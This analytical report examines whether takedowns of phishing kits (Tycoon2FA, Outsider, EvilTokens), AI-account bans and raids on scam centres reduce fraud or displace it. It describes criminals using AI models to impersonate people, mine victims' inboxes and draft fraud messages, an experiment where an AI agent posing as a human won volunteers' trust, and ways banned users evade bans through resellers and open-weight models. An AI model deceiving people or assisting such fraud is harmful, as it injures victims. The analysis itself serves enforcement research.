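Microsoft's third-quarter report, *Email threat landscape* (2026), extends the series to July. The table combines its totals with the monthly percentage changes in the two earlier reports. The figures for December, January, March and April are calculated from those changes.

| Month | Tycoon2FA messages | Change from the month before |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 13.4 million | |
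| January 2026 | 6.2 million | −54% |
| February | 8.9 million | +44% |
| March (seizure on the 4th) | 7.6 million | −15% |
| April | 5.9 million | −22% |
| May | 1.5 million | −74% |
| June | 1.2 million | −20% |
| July | 21,000 | −98% |

More than half of the decline between February and June came in May, two months after the seizure. Takedowns normally have their largest effect immediately, as the McColo shutdown did, so the delay needs an explanation.

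The seizure may have worked slowly. Customers who had paid for a month might have stayed until their subscriptions ran out and then not renewed. Tycoon2FA also did not leave Cloudflare until late March, and the services it used instead may have been worse. More than 40% of its new domains in the second quarter used Russia's .ru domain, which Microsoft took as a sign that the operators were still looking for suitable hosting.

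Something unrelated to the March domain seizures may also have reduced phishing in May. Based on Microsoft's monthly totals and Tycoon2FA's share of CAPTCHA pages, an estimated 6.9 million CAPTCHA messages led to other services in April and 2.4 million in May, a fall of roughly 66%. That is close to Tycoon2FA's own fall of 74%, although nobody had seized the other services' domains in March. Phishing messages with QR codes also fell by 38% in May, and those with malicious PDF attachments by 41%.

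A common cause, such as the loss of a large sending service or a change in how phishers deliver their links, could explain falls like these. In that case, the seizure caused less of the fall in May than Microsoft's 92% implies. The comparison is rough because it uses shares of pages and totals of messages. Some former Tycoon2FA customers may also have moved to the other services, which would make those services an unreliable control group.

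The near-disappearance in July is harder to attribute to a general trend, since Microsoft detected about as much phishing overall that summer as before. The operators may have closed the service, or they and their customers may have changed the code so much that Microsoft no longer recognised it as Tycoon2FA. Microsoft's count would fall whether phishers quit or made new pages that Microsoft labels differently.

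Slight evidence supports the second explanation. CAPTCHA phishing began to grow again in the third quarter, partly through SVG image files, which Tycoon2FA's customers had favoured. The evidence is weak because other phishers use SVG files too. But the technique recovered when the Tycoon2FA brand had almost vanished, much as booter attacks recovered after the seized booters had lost most of their visitors.

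### Outsider and its 700 new pages

In June 2026 the FBI acted against another phishing kit, Outsider, in Operation Ghost Hook. IntelFusions' *Microsoft disrupts AI phishing kit that hit 12,000 inboxes* (2026) reports that the kit had rebuilt 700 pages by September. The source does not mention arrests or any use of AI in the Outsider case.

Outsider's domain counts before and after the operation cover different periods, so the difference between them doesn't establish a 93% reduction. The earlier count of about 10,000 is a total built up before June, while the later 700 appeared in at most about three months, or roughly 230 a month.

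How far Outsider has recovered depends on how long it took to accumulate its 10,000 domains. If it took one year, Outsider was adding about 830 a month, and the new rate is 28% of that, which is a serious setback. If it took three years, the old rate was about 280 a month, and the new rate is 84% of that, which is an almost complete recovery.

Pages and domains are also different units, so if the 700 pages sat on 100 domains, the recovery in domains would be much smaller than either estimate. A useful comparison would count new domains in the three months before June and the three months after, and how many people each set deceived.

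### EvilTokens and device-code phishing

EvilTokens appeared in February 2026 and is the clearest case of AI-enabled fraud among the four services. Customers paid $1,500 to join and then $500 a month. Its main method was device-code phishing, which abuses a login system meant for televisions, printers and other devices without a proper keyboard. The victim receives a code and enters it on a genuine Microsoft page, without realising that this approves the criminal's login. The criminal doesn't need the victim's password and can keep access even after the victim changes it.

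AI helped criminals write the emails, and it helped them more once they were inside an account. *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026) describes an assistant that could summarise and translate a victim's emails, find conversations about payments, work out who could authorise a transfer and draft messages in the name of someone the target trusted. Microsoft said this work used to take criminals days or weeks and now took minutes. The operators had also built much of the platform with AI, using several companies' models.

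Some of Tycoon2FA's customers probably moved to device-code phishing, which would be tactical displacement. Okta saw strong similarities between earlier Tycoon2FA campaigns and recent device-code ones, including in how they tried to avoid analysis. The security company Proofpoint found a device-code email with an attachment that reused part of a Tycoon2FA link. Barracuda found another campaign whose code contained motivational comments, a distinctive habit of Tycoon2FA's developers.

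The timing also suggests displacement. Coralogix's *Evil Token* repeats a Microsoft observation that criminals launched 10 to 15 separate device-code campaigns every day from mid-March, less than two weeks after the Tycoon2FA seizure.

But the seizure can't have created EvilTokens, which had opened the month before. Device-code phishing also gets past many of the extra login checks that companies had introduced, so phishers might have taken it up that spring even if Tycoon2FA had stayed online. Shared code shows that somebody reused Tycoon2FA's tools, but it doesn't show that the person had been a customer or would have kept using the service without the seizure.

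Going by Microsoft's victim counts, EvilTokens alone could have made up for only about half of Tycoon2FA's average monthly victims, even if all its customers had come from Tycoon2FA. Microsoft linked EvilTokens to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes between February and September, or about 1,600 a month, while Tycoon2FA had averaged about 3,100 victims a month. This estimate is rough because Tycoon2FA may have had fewer victims than its average by early 2026, and other services also offered device-code phishing. A compromised company inbox that an AI assistant searches for payments may also lead to larger losses than an ordinary stolen login.

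In September 2026, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a cybersecurity group for the health sector, obtained a US court order against the phishing service EvilTokens. Microsoft and its partners seized 50 websites and disabled another 150 domains. London's Metropolitan Police arrested two men, whom Microsoft described as alleged operators, and released them on bail. Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) ranks the service among the leading phishing platforms seven months after its launch.

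This operation went further than the Tycoon2FA seizure because it combined arrests with the loss of infrastructure. OpenAI was among the companies that helped. If losing skilled people delays recovery more than losing domains does, EvilTokens should take longer to recover than Tycoon2FA did in CrowdStrike's data. However, Microsoft believes others may have supported the service, so the two arrests may not have removed everyone who could rebuild it.

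Criminals who already had access to a victim's inbox didn't necessarily lose it when EvilTokens went offline, just as session cookies stolen through Tycoon2FA could stay valid. *See No EvilTokens* (Daniel, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the security company SpyCloud contributed data on more than 8,700 compromised accounts to the takedown. If the owners of those accounts were warned and cut off the intruders, they benefited whether or not EvilTokens returns.

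### Fraudulent calls at work

The other possible form of tactical displacement is from email to voice calls. Criminals call employees through Microsoft Teams, often pretending to be the company's IT help desk. Weekly attempts rose by 31% from April to May and by another 27% in June, as Tycoon2FA's email volume fell sharply. By the end of June, they were almost ten times as frequent as in mid-2025.

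About half of that growth had happened by January 2026, two months before the seizure of Tycoon2FA's domains. Microsoft says that weekly attempts increased by roughly 80% during the first half of 2026. If they ended at ten times the mid-2025 level, they must have started the year at about five and a half times that level.

Calling people takes different skills from sending them a link, and someone who paid $350 a month for a ready-made phishing page can't necessarily impersonate an IT technician by phone. The customers who could switch to calling may have been the more capable ones, but Microsoft didn't trace any callers back to Tycoon2FA. More of the calls were going unanswered or ending quickly, so the number of attempts probably grew faster than the number of victims.

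### After September 2026

Total phishing volume can't show how much of the lost activity moved to other services. Microsoft detected 8.3 billion email threats in the first quarter of 2026, 7.6 billion in the second and 7.3 billion in the third. Tycoon2FA's 8.9 million messages in February were about 0.3% of that month's total, so the total would look about the same whether they all moved or all stopped.

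Tycoon2FA's share of phishing depends on how phishing is defined. Microsoft attributed 62% of the phishing attempts it blocked in mid-2025 to the service, which sent more than 30 million emails in one month during that period. If those emails made up 62% of the total, the total would have been about 50 million that month, not billions. The 62% must refer to a much narrower category than all phishing, so it doesn't mean that removing Tycoon2FA could have eliminated most phishing.

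In September 2026, the month of the EvilTokens operation, Microsoft detected almost 3 billion email threats, 41% more than in August. The takedown is a poor explanation for the increase, because Microsoft announced it on September 22, when most of the month had passed, and EvilTokens was small compared with an increase of more than 800 million messages. The third-quarter report covers only eight days after the announcement, too few to show whether EvilTokens' customers had moved to other services.

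On October 14, Microsoft and Health-ISAC seized domains behind YAM Store, CoGUI and Iron Man, part of a Chinese-language phishing market. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Disrupts Chinese-Language Phishing Market Behind 1B+ Messages*, links the market to more than a billion messages. Microsoft's *The hidden network* (2026) describes a connected group of kit operators and a marketplace that sold them tools and infrastructure.

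Acting against the marketplace and the kits together should make it harder for customers to switch to a familiar alternative. It also gives researchers a better chance to detect displacement, because monthly variation is less likely to hide a network of this size than it was to hide Tycoon2FA. They would need counts for competing Chinese-language kits from before October 14 and a way to recognise the same customers when they switch kits.

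## Evidence on how AI changes the cost of starting again

If AI lets a fraudster rebuild in an afternoon what used to take a month, takedowns should displace more fraud and prevent less of it. This argument has four premises:

1. AI makes new sites and messages cheaper.
2. It lowers the skill that fraud requires.
3. It makes rebuilding faster.
4. After a takedown, what holds offenders back is a shortage of money, skill or time, rather than the loss of trust, customers or a way to cash out.

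Cheaper rebuilding doesn't always change what an offender does. The hypothetical fraudster described earlier makes $200 a day more from a fake bank site than from anything else. If AI cuts the cost of a replacement site from $50 to $5, the fraudster recovers that cost in 36 minutes instead of six hours, but would rebuild at either price.

In the earlier example, police destroy something worth $10,000 and return after 30 days, so a fraudster who rebuilds loses $4,000. If AI halves the cost of rebuilding, the fraudster makes $1,000 instead, and so starts again. AI should therefore increase displacement mainly if it makes the expensive parts of a fraud network cheaper.

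### The price of sites and conversations

Fake investment platforms were cheap before anyone used AI to make them. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from romance scams that end in a fake investment. Most were low-level workers, predominantly trafficking survivors. One interviewee had heard from a team leader that a copy of a trading platform cost a little over $200, including the source code. AI website builders may push that price towards zero, but $200 is already trivial for a business whose victims often lose tens of thousands of dollars each.

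Conversation with victims is expensive because it takes many staff. In one division of a fraud gang in Myanmar, 87% of the roughly 300 staff found victims and built up their trust. If AI could do that work, a gang of that size that lost its workforce in a raid could start again with about 40 people. This possibility is the strongest reason to expect AI to increase displacement.

When the researchers asked 34 of the insiders about AI, from late 2024 into 2025, all of them said they used ChatGPT in their daily work to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. But none described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because using trafficked workers was still cheaper than paying an AI company for each message.

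Anthropic found that a China-based studio had built more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to pose as people on them. In two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 users, an average of up to 94 per user. The apps claimed that everyone on them was human and charged users to keep talking.

The studio still recruited people for live video calls, about one person for every three AI personas. Its scheme was also simpler than investment fraud, because it charged for the conversation itself and didn't have to persuade anyone to transfer their savings. Even so, at least one operator had found it worthwhile to automate most of the conversation.

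### How much skill AI replaces

AI has made language less of a barrier. The Associated Press's *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026) describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a scam centre in Myanmar. He posed as a 28-year-old woman from Singapore and chatted with more than 100 people in a typical shift, using software built on American AI models. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month. He could hardly have done this without machine translation, but there is no comparable figure for a worker without AI.

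A compound with such software can also recruit people who don't speak the victims' language, so lost workers should be easier to replace. But these workers may not need AI to learn how to commit fraud. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that the compounds already had scripts to copy and paste, and already trained people with no experience.

In a 2025 scam that offered people money for simple online tasks, OpenAI found that the early messages didn't appear to come from its models, though the scammers often used ChatGPT for translation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports more generally that offenders were adding AI to their existing methods. Expert Insights' *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams* describes other apps from the scam compounds that translate messages and suggest effective replies, while a worker still runs the scam.

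AI has changed the most skilled work least. According to the insiders, workers had to hand a victim over to senior staff before large sums were extracted. A mistake at that stage could waste weeks of preparation, so managers didn't trust AI with it. Arresting a few of these senior staff might therefore do more lasting damage to a network than removing 200 workers who chat with victims.

### A week of texting with an AI

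Gressel and colleagues also tested whether AI could build trust as well as a person can. They told volunteers the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted with two partners for seven days. One partner was a person, and the other was an AI agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, that posed as a person. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

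Of the 22 volunteers who finished, about ten (46%) did what the AI asked and about four (18%) did what the person asked. They also scored the AI higher on trust questionnaires (*p* = 0.007) and sent it most of their messages, and one called its companionship "almost addictive".

A difference of six people is weak evidence, and the test wasn't quite even. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle app, so some volunteers may have preferred one app to the other. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, while many real scammers have months of practice. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled had dropped out.

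The result still makes it plausible that AI could replace the workers who build trust, especially since newer models are more capable. It is much weaker evidence about the final stage of a scam, because installing a free app is very different from sending a stranger $50,000.

### Whether rebuilding was ever slow

Many offenders rebuilt in less than a day without AI, so it can't save them much time. In 2016, Hutchings and colleagues' interviewees were already seeing new phishing sites appear within minutes or hours of a takedown. The December 2022 booter seizures came two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and half of the booters that returned were back within 19 hours.

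AI could save more work on complicated software. The clearest example in Anthropic's 2026 report is a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. The group also used AI to set up domains and hosting for phishing. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also finds that AI has helped attackers develop infrastructure faster.

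A fraud gang could presumably do the same, but nobody seems to have documented one that used AI to recover from a takedown. EvilTokens would be a good test because its operators built much of it with AI, but the action against it is recent. There is no evidence on whether AI helped Outsider rebuild.

### What AI can't easily replace

The argument depends most on its least supported claim, that a lack of money, skill and time is what holds offenders back. Booter operators restored their sites within hours but did not win back most of their visitors, and AI would have done little to help them regain that traffic.

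Fraudsters also need a way to reach victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) compares several scams and political influence campaigns that used AI-generated content, and finds that the content doesn't seem to have determined their success. Some posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, probably because some of the accounts were more popular. A fake dating agency in the same report relied on targeted social media adverts. Even if AI writes an advert in seconds, the gang still needs an account that can publish it.

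Scammers treat such accounts as replaceable. Google's *Our latest fraud and scams advisory* describes gangs that pose as police officers and register Google accounts in bulk. Losing one account hardly matters to a gang with spares, whether or not it uses AI. Cashing out is a bigger obstacle, and there is little public evidence that AI makes it easier to find a trustworthy money launderer.

The argument fits a lone phisher better, because someone who steals logins for their own use has no customers to win back. But that phisher's sites and messages were already cheap before AI. AI seems mostly to reduce costs that were too low to stop anyone, and to leave the more serious obstacles in place. The main exception is talking to victims, which requires expensive labour that AI is beginning to take over.

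### What happened after AI companies banned fraudsters

AI companies can see some of this work directly, and they publish cases in which they have stopped it.

| Case | What the AI did | How the company found it | Return or switch reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Cambodian network, July 2026 | Wrote and translated messages, created personas and forged documents | Lead from WhatsApp | None |
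| OpenAI, "Date Bait", February 2026 | Wrote adverts and messages, ran a chatbot, reported on each victim | Not stated | None |
| OpenAI, "False Witness", February 2026 | Invented lawyers, forged documents, translated messages | Not stated | None |
| Anthropic, dating apps, September 2026 | Conducted most of the conversations | Not stated | None, but the studio already used several companies' models |

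The Cambodian network was probably based in or around Poipet, a border city known for scam compounds. OpenAI estimates from the scammers' messages that they may have been in contact with hundreds of targets. Some messages mentioned individual victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't confirm these losses and doesn't know the total.

"Date Bait" was a fake dating agency that targeted men in Indonesia and probably defrauded hundreds of them a month. Its adverts led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, and scammers then took over on Telegram with help from ChatGPT. "False Witness" used fake law firms to target scam victims, offering to recover their losses for a fee. Both operations very likely came from Cambodia.

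None of these accounts mentions the same fraudsters returning or moving to another model, but that is weak evidence that they stopped. A company sees only its own service, so it cannot tell from its records whether scammers quit or switched to a competitor. It may also fail to recognise scammers who return under new identities. Anthropic also says it publishes notable cases rather than typical ones.

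Banned users have returned in cases that didn't involve fraud. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave biologists in unsupported countries access to its models. The operator returned within days, and it also changed the platform to send biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, Alibaba quickly switched to other accounts.

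A model's refusal to help can have as little effect as a ban. OpenAI's model refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an influence campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without the model's help.

Fraud gangs may have less money and technical skill than these users, but some can buy access from the same kind of supplier. Anthropic found that the dating-app studio used resellers to get and rotate its access to AI models. Google Threat Intelligence Group has also seen criminals and state-backed groups use organised services to replace lost AI accounts. A ban will therefore probably interrupt a gang only briefly if it has a good reseller, and for longer if it doesn't.

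WhatsApp could better measure the effect of a ChatGPT ban by studying past bans for which it already has the records. It could count how many messages the scammers' accounts sent, and how many replies they got, before and after each ban. In the Cambodian case, WhatsApp recognised the network before OpenAI did, so it could have collected this data by letting some accounts run for a week, but that would have put victims at risk.

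### Software sold to scam centres

Many scammers get AI models through software that others sell. Researchers at the US nonprofit C4ADS worked with the Associated Press to investigate two sets of these tools for *Deceptive by Design* (2026). They interviewed scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines, downloaded some of the programs and examined the code to see which AI models the programs used.

KT Smart Translation lets a worker chat on 14 social media and messaging platforms in more than 100 languages. It includes a GPT-4-powered chatbot that learns details about a profession and helps the worker pose as someone in it. Supervisors can have any conversation translated into Chinese.

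The other set came from a company called 007TG. One of its products gathered conversations from 15 platforms in one place, suggested replies and let scammers pass victims to each other. Another, CloudSeven, monitored workers' screens and produced AI reports on their behaviour. Its code could connect to more than 20 AI models and providers, from the United States, China and France. C4ADS points out that users who lost access to one could easily switch to another. The code doesn't show which models customers used.

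Some features protected a gang's business without using AI. According to C4ADS, one 007TG product offered to transfer data permanently from banned accounts. If that worked, a scammer who lost a WhatsApp account could still have a record of the victims, which is harder to replace than the account.

The software's customers seem to have made a profit. TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, told the Associated Press that scammers who bought AI tools of this kind took in tens of millions of dollars. After the Associated Press shared its findings, OpenAI banned three accounts. Even one account can matter a lot if a software seller uses it to supply many scammers.

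007TG closed in December 2025. It said hackers had damaged its servers beyond repair, but C4ADS couldn't establish the real cause. Trading in the public Telegram groups of Tudou Guarantee, a guarantee marketplace, stopped at about the same time, so scammers may have lost both their software and a place to trade.

C4ADS then found web pages for 007TG that sent visitors to a rival, Haiwang SCRM. Chinese authorities had seized Haiwang's own website in late 2025. The pages show that somebody tried to move 007TG's customers to another product, but not how many switched or whether they defrauded fewer people in the meantime.

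Nobody appears to have measured that, although TRM Labs may have the data to try. It could compare how much 007TG's customers took in before and after December 2025, using KT's customers as a control. If 007TG's customers earned less for a few weeks and then recovered, they probably found a substitute. The closure of Tudou Guarantee would complicate the comparison, unless it affected both groups equally.

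### Models that nobody can withdraw

A company can ban a gang from using a model that runs on the company's own computers, but it can't take back a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, which is a trained model that its developer has published for anyone to download.

CloudSeven's code lists several model families with open-weight versions, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral. A case outside fraud provides direct evidence of local use. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system used a model running on local computers and kept working.

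Scam workers seem to have preferred commercial AI services, at least until 2025. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI used ChatGPT, and managers told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. That fear may not stop gangs from running a model on their own computers, because such a model needn't send anything to China. Convenience probably explains the preference better, since a local model needs suitable hardware and someone to maintain it.

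Open-weight models limit how much a ban can achieve. Suppose a gang makes $1,000 a day with a commercial model and could make $950 with one it runs itself, after all costs. Even a perfect, permanent ban would reduce its income by only $50 a day, plus whatever it lost while switching. The gap may well be small for romance scams, because the models that did well in the texting experiment were already old by late 2026, and tasks such as translating messages don't require the best model available.

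### Do scams earn more because of AI?

Chainalysis, another company that traces cryptocurrency, compared scams that had made traceable payments to sellers of AI tools with scams that hadn't. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* reports that the AI-linked scams took in an average of $3.2 million each, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for the others.

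AI may well have increased their income, but successful gangs also have more money to spend on AI. An invented example shows how far this could go. Suppose that large gangs make $5 million and small ones $500,000, whether or not they use AI. If 60% of the AI-linked gangs are large and only 5% of the others are, the averages are:

- AI-linked: 0.60 × $5 million + 0.40 × $500,000 = $3.2 million
- Others: 0.05 × $5 million + 0.95 × $500,000 = $725,000

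That reproduces almost the whole difference, although AI has no effect at all in the example.

The number of payments also suggests that scale matters. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* reports that AI-linked scams averaged 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89 for the others. The AI-linked scams had nine times as many daily transfers but 4.5 times the revenue, so if both kinds lasted equally long, they made about half as much per transfer. The article concludes that they reached more people and persuaded more of them, but its figures don't distinguish new victims from repeat payments or include how many people refused.

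Tracing may exaggerate the difference too, because a gang that makes more payments gives investigators more chances to spot one to an AI seller. The other group may also have used AI. A worker who uses an ordinary ChatGPT account leaves no such payment to trace, and in Gressel and colleagues' interviews everyone used ChatGPT. So Chainalysis may have compared gangs that bought specialised software with gangs that didn't.

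Following the same gangs over time would be more informative. If their income rose after they first paid for AI, while the income of similar gangs that hadn't yet bought it stayed flat, AI would be a much more likely cause. But higher earnings wouldn't always mean more displacement. A profitable scam is more worth rebuilding, but if AI makes every other scam equally profitable, the offender has no extra reason to return to the old one.

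### AI services as targets for enforcement

Dependence on AI could also make fraud easier to disrupt, because thousands of scammers who once needed only a phone and a script may now rely on a few companies to translate messages and write replies. According to Security Affairs' *Google*, most offenders can't build their own models, so they use established services such as Gemini. Xanthorox's sellers advertised it as a private AI for crime, but it combined commercial and open-source tools. When a criminal product depends on a commercial model, the model's owner can cut off all of the product's customers at once.

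C4ADS suggests that AI companies verify the identity of anyone who wants to build software on their models and adopt a standard way to report abuse. Identity checks would make it harder to replace a banned account, which is currently easy for anyone with a reseller. But most of the major companies would have to adopt them. A software seller like CloudSeven, which lists many models, might lose little if only one company were strict.

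Finding the scammers is also difficult, because friendly conversation looks harmless. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-scam dialogues through three popular safety filters, which flagged none of them. Anthropic had a similar problem with the dating apps. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. This makes outside leads, such as WhatsApp's, particularly valuable.

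AI companies may also hold records of a scam's victims, which a domain registrar never sees. The "Date Bait" scammers had ChatGPT write daily reports that listed each victim and estimated how much more money they could take from that person. Police who got such a report quickly could phone the victims before they made another payment, even if the scammers had already moved to a different model.

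## Reports from raids on scam centres and their payment marketplaces

Raids and asset freezes target a scam centre's managers, workers and money, which banning its AI accounts leaves in place. The governments that carry them out publish exact figures for arrests and frozen money, but almost nothing on whether fewer people lost their savings afterwards. The best before-and-after data cover the guarantee marketplaces where scam centres buy services and launder money, because cryptocurrency payments leave a public record.

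### The operations of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 the US attorney for the District of Columbia, Jeanine Pirro, launched the Scam Center Strike Force, which brings together prosecutors, the FBI and the Secret Service. That same month the Karen National Liberation Army, an armed group in Myanmar, seized a compound called Shunda. The Justice Department alleges in *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers* that managers there held trafficked workers captive and threatened them with torture to make them defraud people. The FBI later searched thousands of phones and hard drives from the site.

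The Strike Force seized a Telegram channel with more than 6,000 followers that recruited workers for a Cambodian compound near the Thai border. The US Treasury sanctioned a Cambodian senator, Kok An, over scam centres in the country. Some compounds there have closed. A photograph in The Straits Times' *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (2026) shows rows of call booths amid debris in the border town of O'Smach in February 2026, but it doesn't show where the scammers went.

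In April 2026, police in Dubai worked with the FBI and China's Ministry of Public Security to close at least nine scam centres. A month later, the Strike Force invited foreign police and companies such as Meta, Google and Coinbase to Washington for a "Disruption Week". Investigators shared information about targets in Southeast Asia, and the companies cut off accounts, servers and internet connections. In October, Britain's National Crime Agency hosted a similar week in London focused on West Africa. The FBI's Operation Blackout is a wider campaign against scam compounds.

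| Operation | People | Sites and accounts | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubai, April 2026 | At least 276 arrests, one of them in Thailand | At least 9 centres | No figure |
| Disruption Week, May 2026 | 7 arrests in Thailand | Over 1.4 million accounts | $3.8 million frozen |
| Madagascar, announced in September 2026 | Dozens of arrests | 13 compounds | No figure |
| West Africa, October 2026 | 28 arrests, 117 people identified as trafficking victims | Over 3.7 million accounts, pages and groups | $11 million "potentially freezable" |
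| Operation Blackout, total by November 2026 | Over 2,200 trafficked workers helped home | More than 29 compounds | Nearly $17 billion seized |

The IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026) and *Scam Center Strike Force announces results of U.S. & private industry* (2026) provide the figures for Dubai and the May week. Markovic's *US seizes nearly $17 billion in global war on scam rings* (2026) provides the Blackout totals. The rows shouldn't be added up, because Blackout includes the Ghanaian raid and an investigation into centres in the United Arab Emirates.

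### What the totals measure

The same person can count as arrested in one announcement and rescued in the next. *Ghana-US operation arrests 130 suspects over alleged $10 million internet fraud* (Addamah, 2026) reports that on October 8, FBI director Kash Patel announced 130 arrests in Ghana and said they included people who had allegedly been trafficked. Five days later, the official count was 19 arrests in Ghana and 117 trafficking victims. That total of 136 is close to the original 130, so officials had probably reclassified most of the people first counted as arrested.

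Arrest counts also depend on the period covered. Fox News reported 63 arrests from the May operation, while the Strike Force listed seven. The difference may be because Fox described a two-week operation and the Strike Force described a four-day meeting.

The account totals are even harder to interpret. Martin (2026) notes in *West African scam compounds raided, more than 100 suspected trafficking victims ‘rescued’* that the Justice Department credited technology companies with removing 3.7 million accounts, pages and groups in October, and that Meta gave the same figure for Facebook and Instagram alone. Either the other companies removed very few or the department's figure excludes their removals. Gangs often have spare accounts, and the announcements don't include the number of removed accounts that were in contact with a victim.

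Frozen money is a more direct loss to the gangs. The Strike Force's running total was $580 million in February 2026, $702 million in April and $938 million in September, an increase of roughly $50 million to $65 million a month. Americans reported losing about $600 million a month to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, so the Strike Force may be stopping a meaningful share of the proceeds, although scammers could have stolen some of the frozen money years earlier. Prosecutors also have to win ownership of the money in court before it can be returned.

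The $11 million from West Africa is further from being paid out to anyone. Investigators still had to trace the money and gather enough evidence to seize it when FBI official Matthew Floyd told reporters that identifying assets was "the easy part" (Starks 2026, *West African scammers targeted in joint international government-industry operation*).

The $17 billion seized in Blackout is far larger than the other sums, but it isn't spread evenly across the compounds. Fox News reports that the part of the campaign covering Tai Chang, a group of compounds in Myanmar, seized $30 million, less than 0.2% of the total. Closing 29 compounds and seizing $17 billion are therefore partly separate achievements.

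Researchers could measure any effect by tracking victims' payments to the raided gangs' wallets before and after the raids, and comparing them with payments to gangs that police left alone. Companies that trace cryptocurrency took part in both disruption weeks, so they may already have the data.

### Managers who moved on

The clearest case of relocation involves two managers from Shunda, Huang Xingshan and Jiang Wen Jie. Prosecutors say that after the compound fell, the two moved to a compound in Cambodia and tried to continue the same kind of fraud. In early 2026 they headed back to Myanmar through Thailand, where police arrested them on immigration charges.

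This is spatial displacement traced through named people, which is rare in research on online crime. It isn't evidence of complete displacement, because the Justice Department says only that the two managers attempted to restart the fraud, and they left Cambodia within a few months. Two people are also too few to show what usually happens, and managers who relocated successfully or gave up are less likely to appear in a court case.

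Websites were easier to replace. After the Strike Force seized a fake investment site used by scammers at Tai Chang, the scam centre was still working, and the scammers launched a similar site at a new address. The Strike Force announced in April 2026 that it had seized that site too.

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) describes movement on a much larger scale in its July 2026 assessment, finding that organised crime once concentrated in Southeast Asia has expanded to other regions, according to Associated Press' *International criminal groups use technology to expand in and beyond Asia* (2026). Geo News' *Crime gangs snare more than $88bn in scams in Asia-Pacific, says UN* (2026) mentions relocating gangs in connection with Myanmar, the Pacific islands and Africa. AsiaOne's *Crime gangs snare more than $113b in scams in Asia-Pacific, UN says* (2026) reports UNODC's conclusion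 that criminals in the region are outpacing crackdowns.

Another way to avoid raids is to work from smaller sites. *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026) surveys scam centres in Asia, Africa, Europe and Latin America. Some are in compounds or large offices, and others are in flats, villas or even prisons. A gang that spread its workers over 20 flats would be harder to find, and a raid on one flat would stop only a small part of its business. But small centres may not have split off from larger ones. To show that raids broke up the compounds, researchers would need counts of centres by size from before and after the raids, and nobody seems to have published any.

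### Relocation or independent growth

Suppose police close ten centres in Myanmar and ten open in West Africa the same year. The total number of centres is unchanged whether or not the gangs moved. If they did, the raids displaced everything they stopped. If the African centres would have opened anyway, there may be ten fewer centres in the world than there would have been without the raids.

A gang can also open a branch abroad without closing its original site. The new centre would then share managers and software with the old one, just as if the gang had relocated, so investigators have to check whether the old site closed.

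| | Relocation | Expansion by the same gang | Independent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | The same people | Some of the same people | Different people |
| Wallets and victim lists | Carried over | Shared | Separate |
| Original site | Closed or much smaller | Still busy | Unaffected by the new one |
| Opening date | Soon after a raid, or just before an expected one | Any time | Any time |

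Shared software is weaker evidence than shared wallets because unrelated gangs can buy the same product. A new centre's opening date can also mislead, because raids happen in so many countries that almost any new centre will open soon after one.

The 13 compounds in Madagascar fit relocation or expansion best, because US officials say Chinese crime syndicates ran them. Investigators could learn more by asking the managers where they had worked before, but that may be difficult because, according to Pirro, the alleged leaders had been "interestingly quickly repatriated to China" (Reddick, 2026, *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy*).

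The Dubai case is ambiguous. The four defendants police caught come from Myanmar and Indonesia, but their nationality doesn't show that their centres had moved from there. The FBI opened its investigation in 2025, so the gangs' operations were probably not a response to the 2026 raids, though they could have been a response to earlier ones.

Much of the fraud in Africa looks home-grown. Early in 2026, Interpol announced 651 arrests across 16 African countries for crimes such as fake investments and fraudulent loan apps. Addamah reports that most of the victims were African. Interpol's *58 arrests in global effort to dismantle West African organized crime groups* describes a Johannesburg syndicate that targeted retirees in English-speaking countries and assigned "conversion" and "retention" agents to different stages of the scam. A gang can develop that division of labour without having moved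 from Asia.

Ghana had scam centres that used trafficked workers before the October operation. allAfrica's *Ghana* (2026) reports that police rescued 33 trafficking victims and arrested 28 suspects in July, in operations against online fraud, trafficking and illegal weapons. The 117 people found in October were waiting to return to Nigeria, which suggests a regional supply of workers. The gangs may still have copied the Asian compounds, but the method could have spread that way without any Asian gang relocating, and raids in Myanmar wouldn't necessarily have caused it.

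Police could test some of these explanations with evidence they already hold, including the 303 devices Ghanaian authorities seized in October. If the wallets and contacts on these devices match those on the phones from Shunda, the two operations were probably connected. A mismatch would make independent growth more likely.

### What happens to the workers

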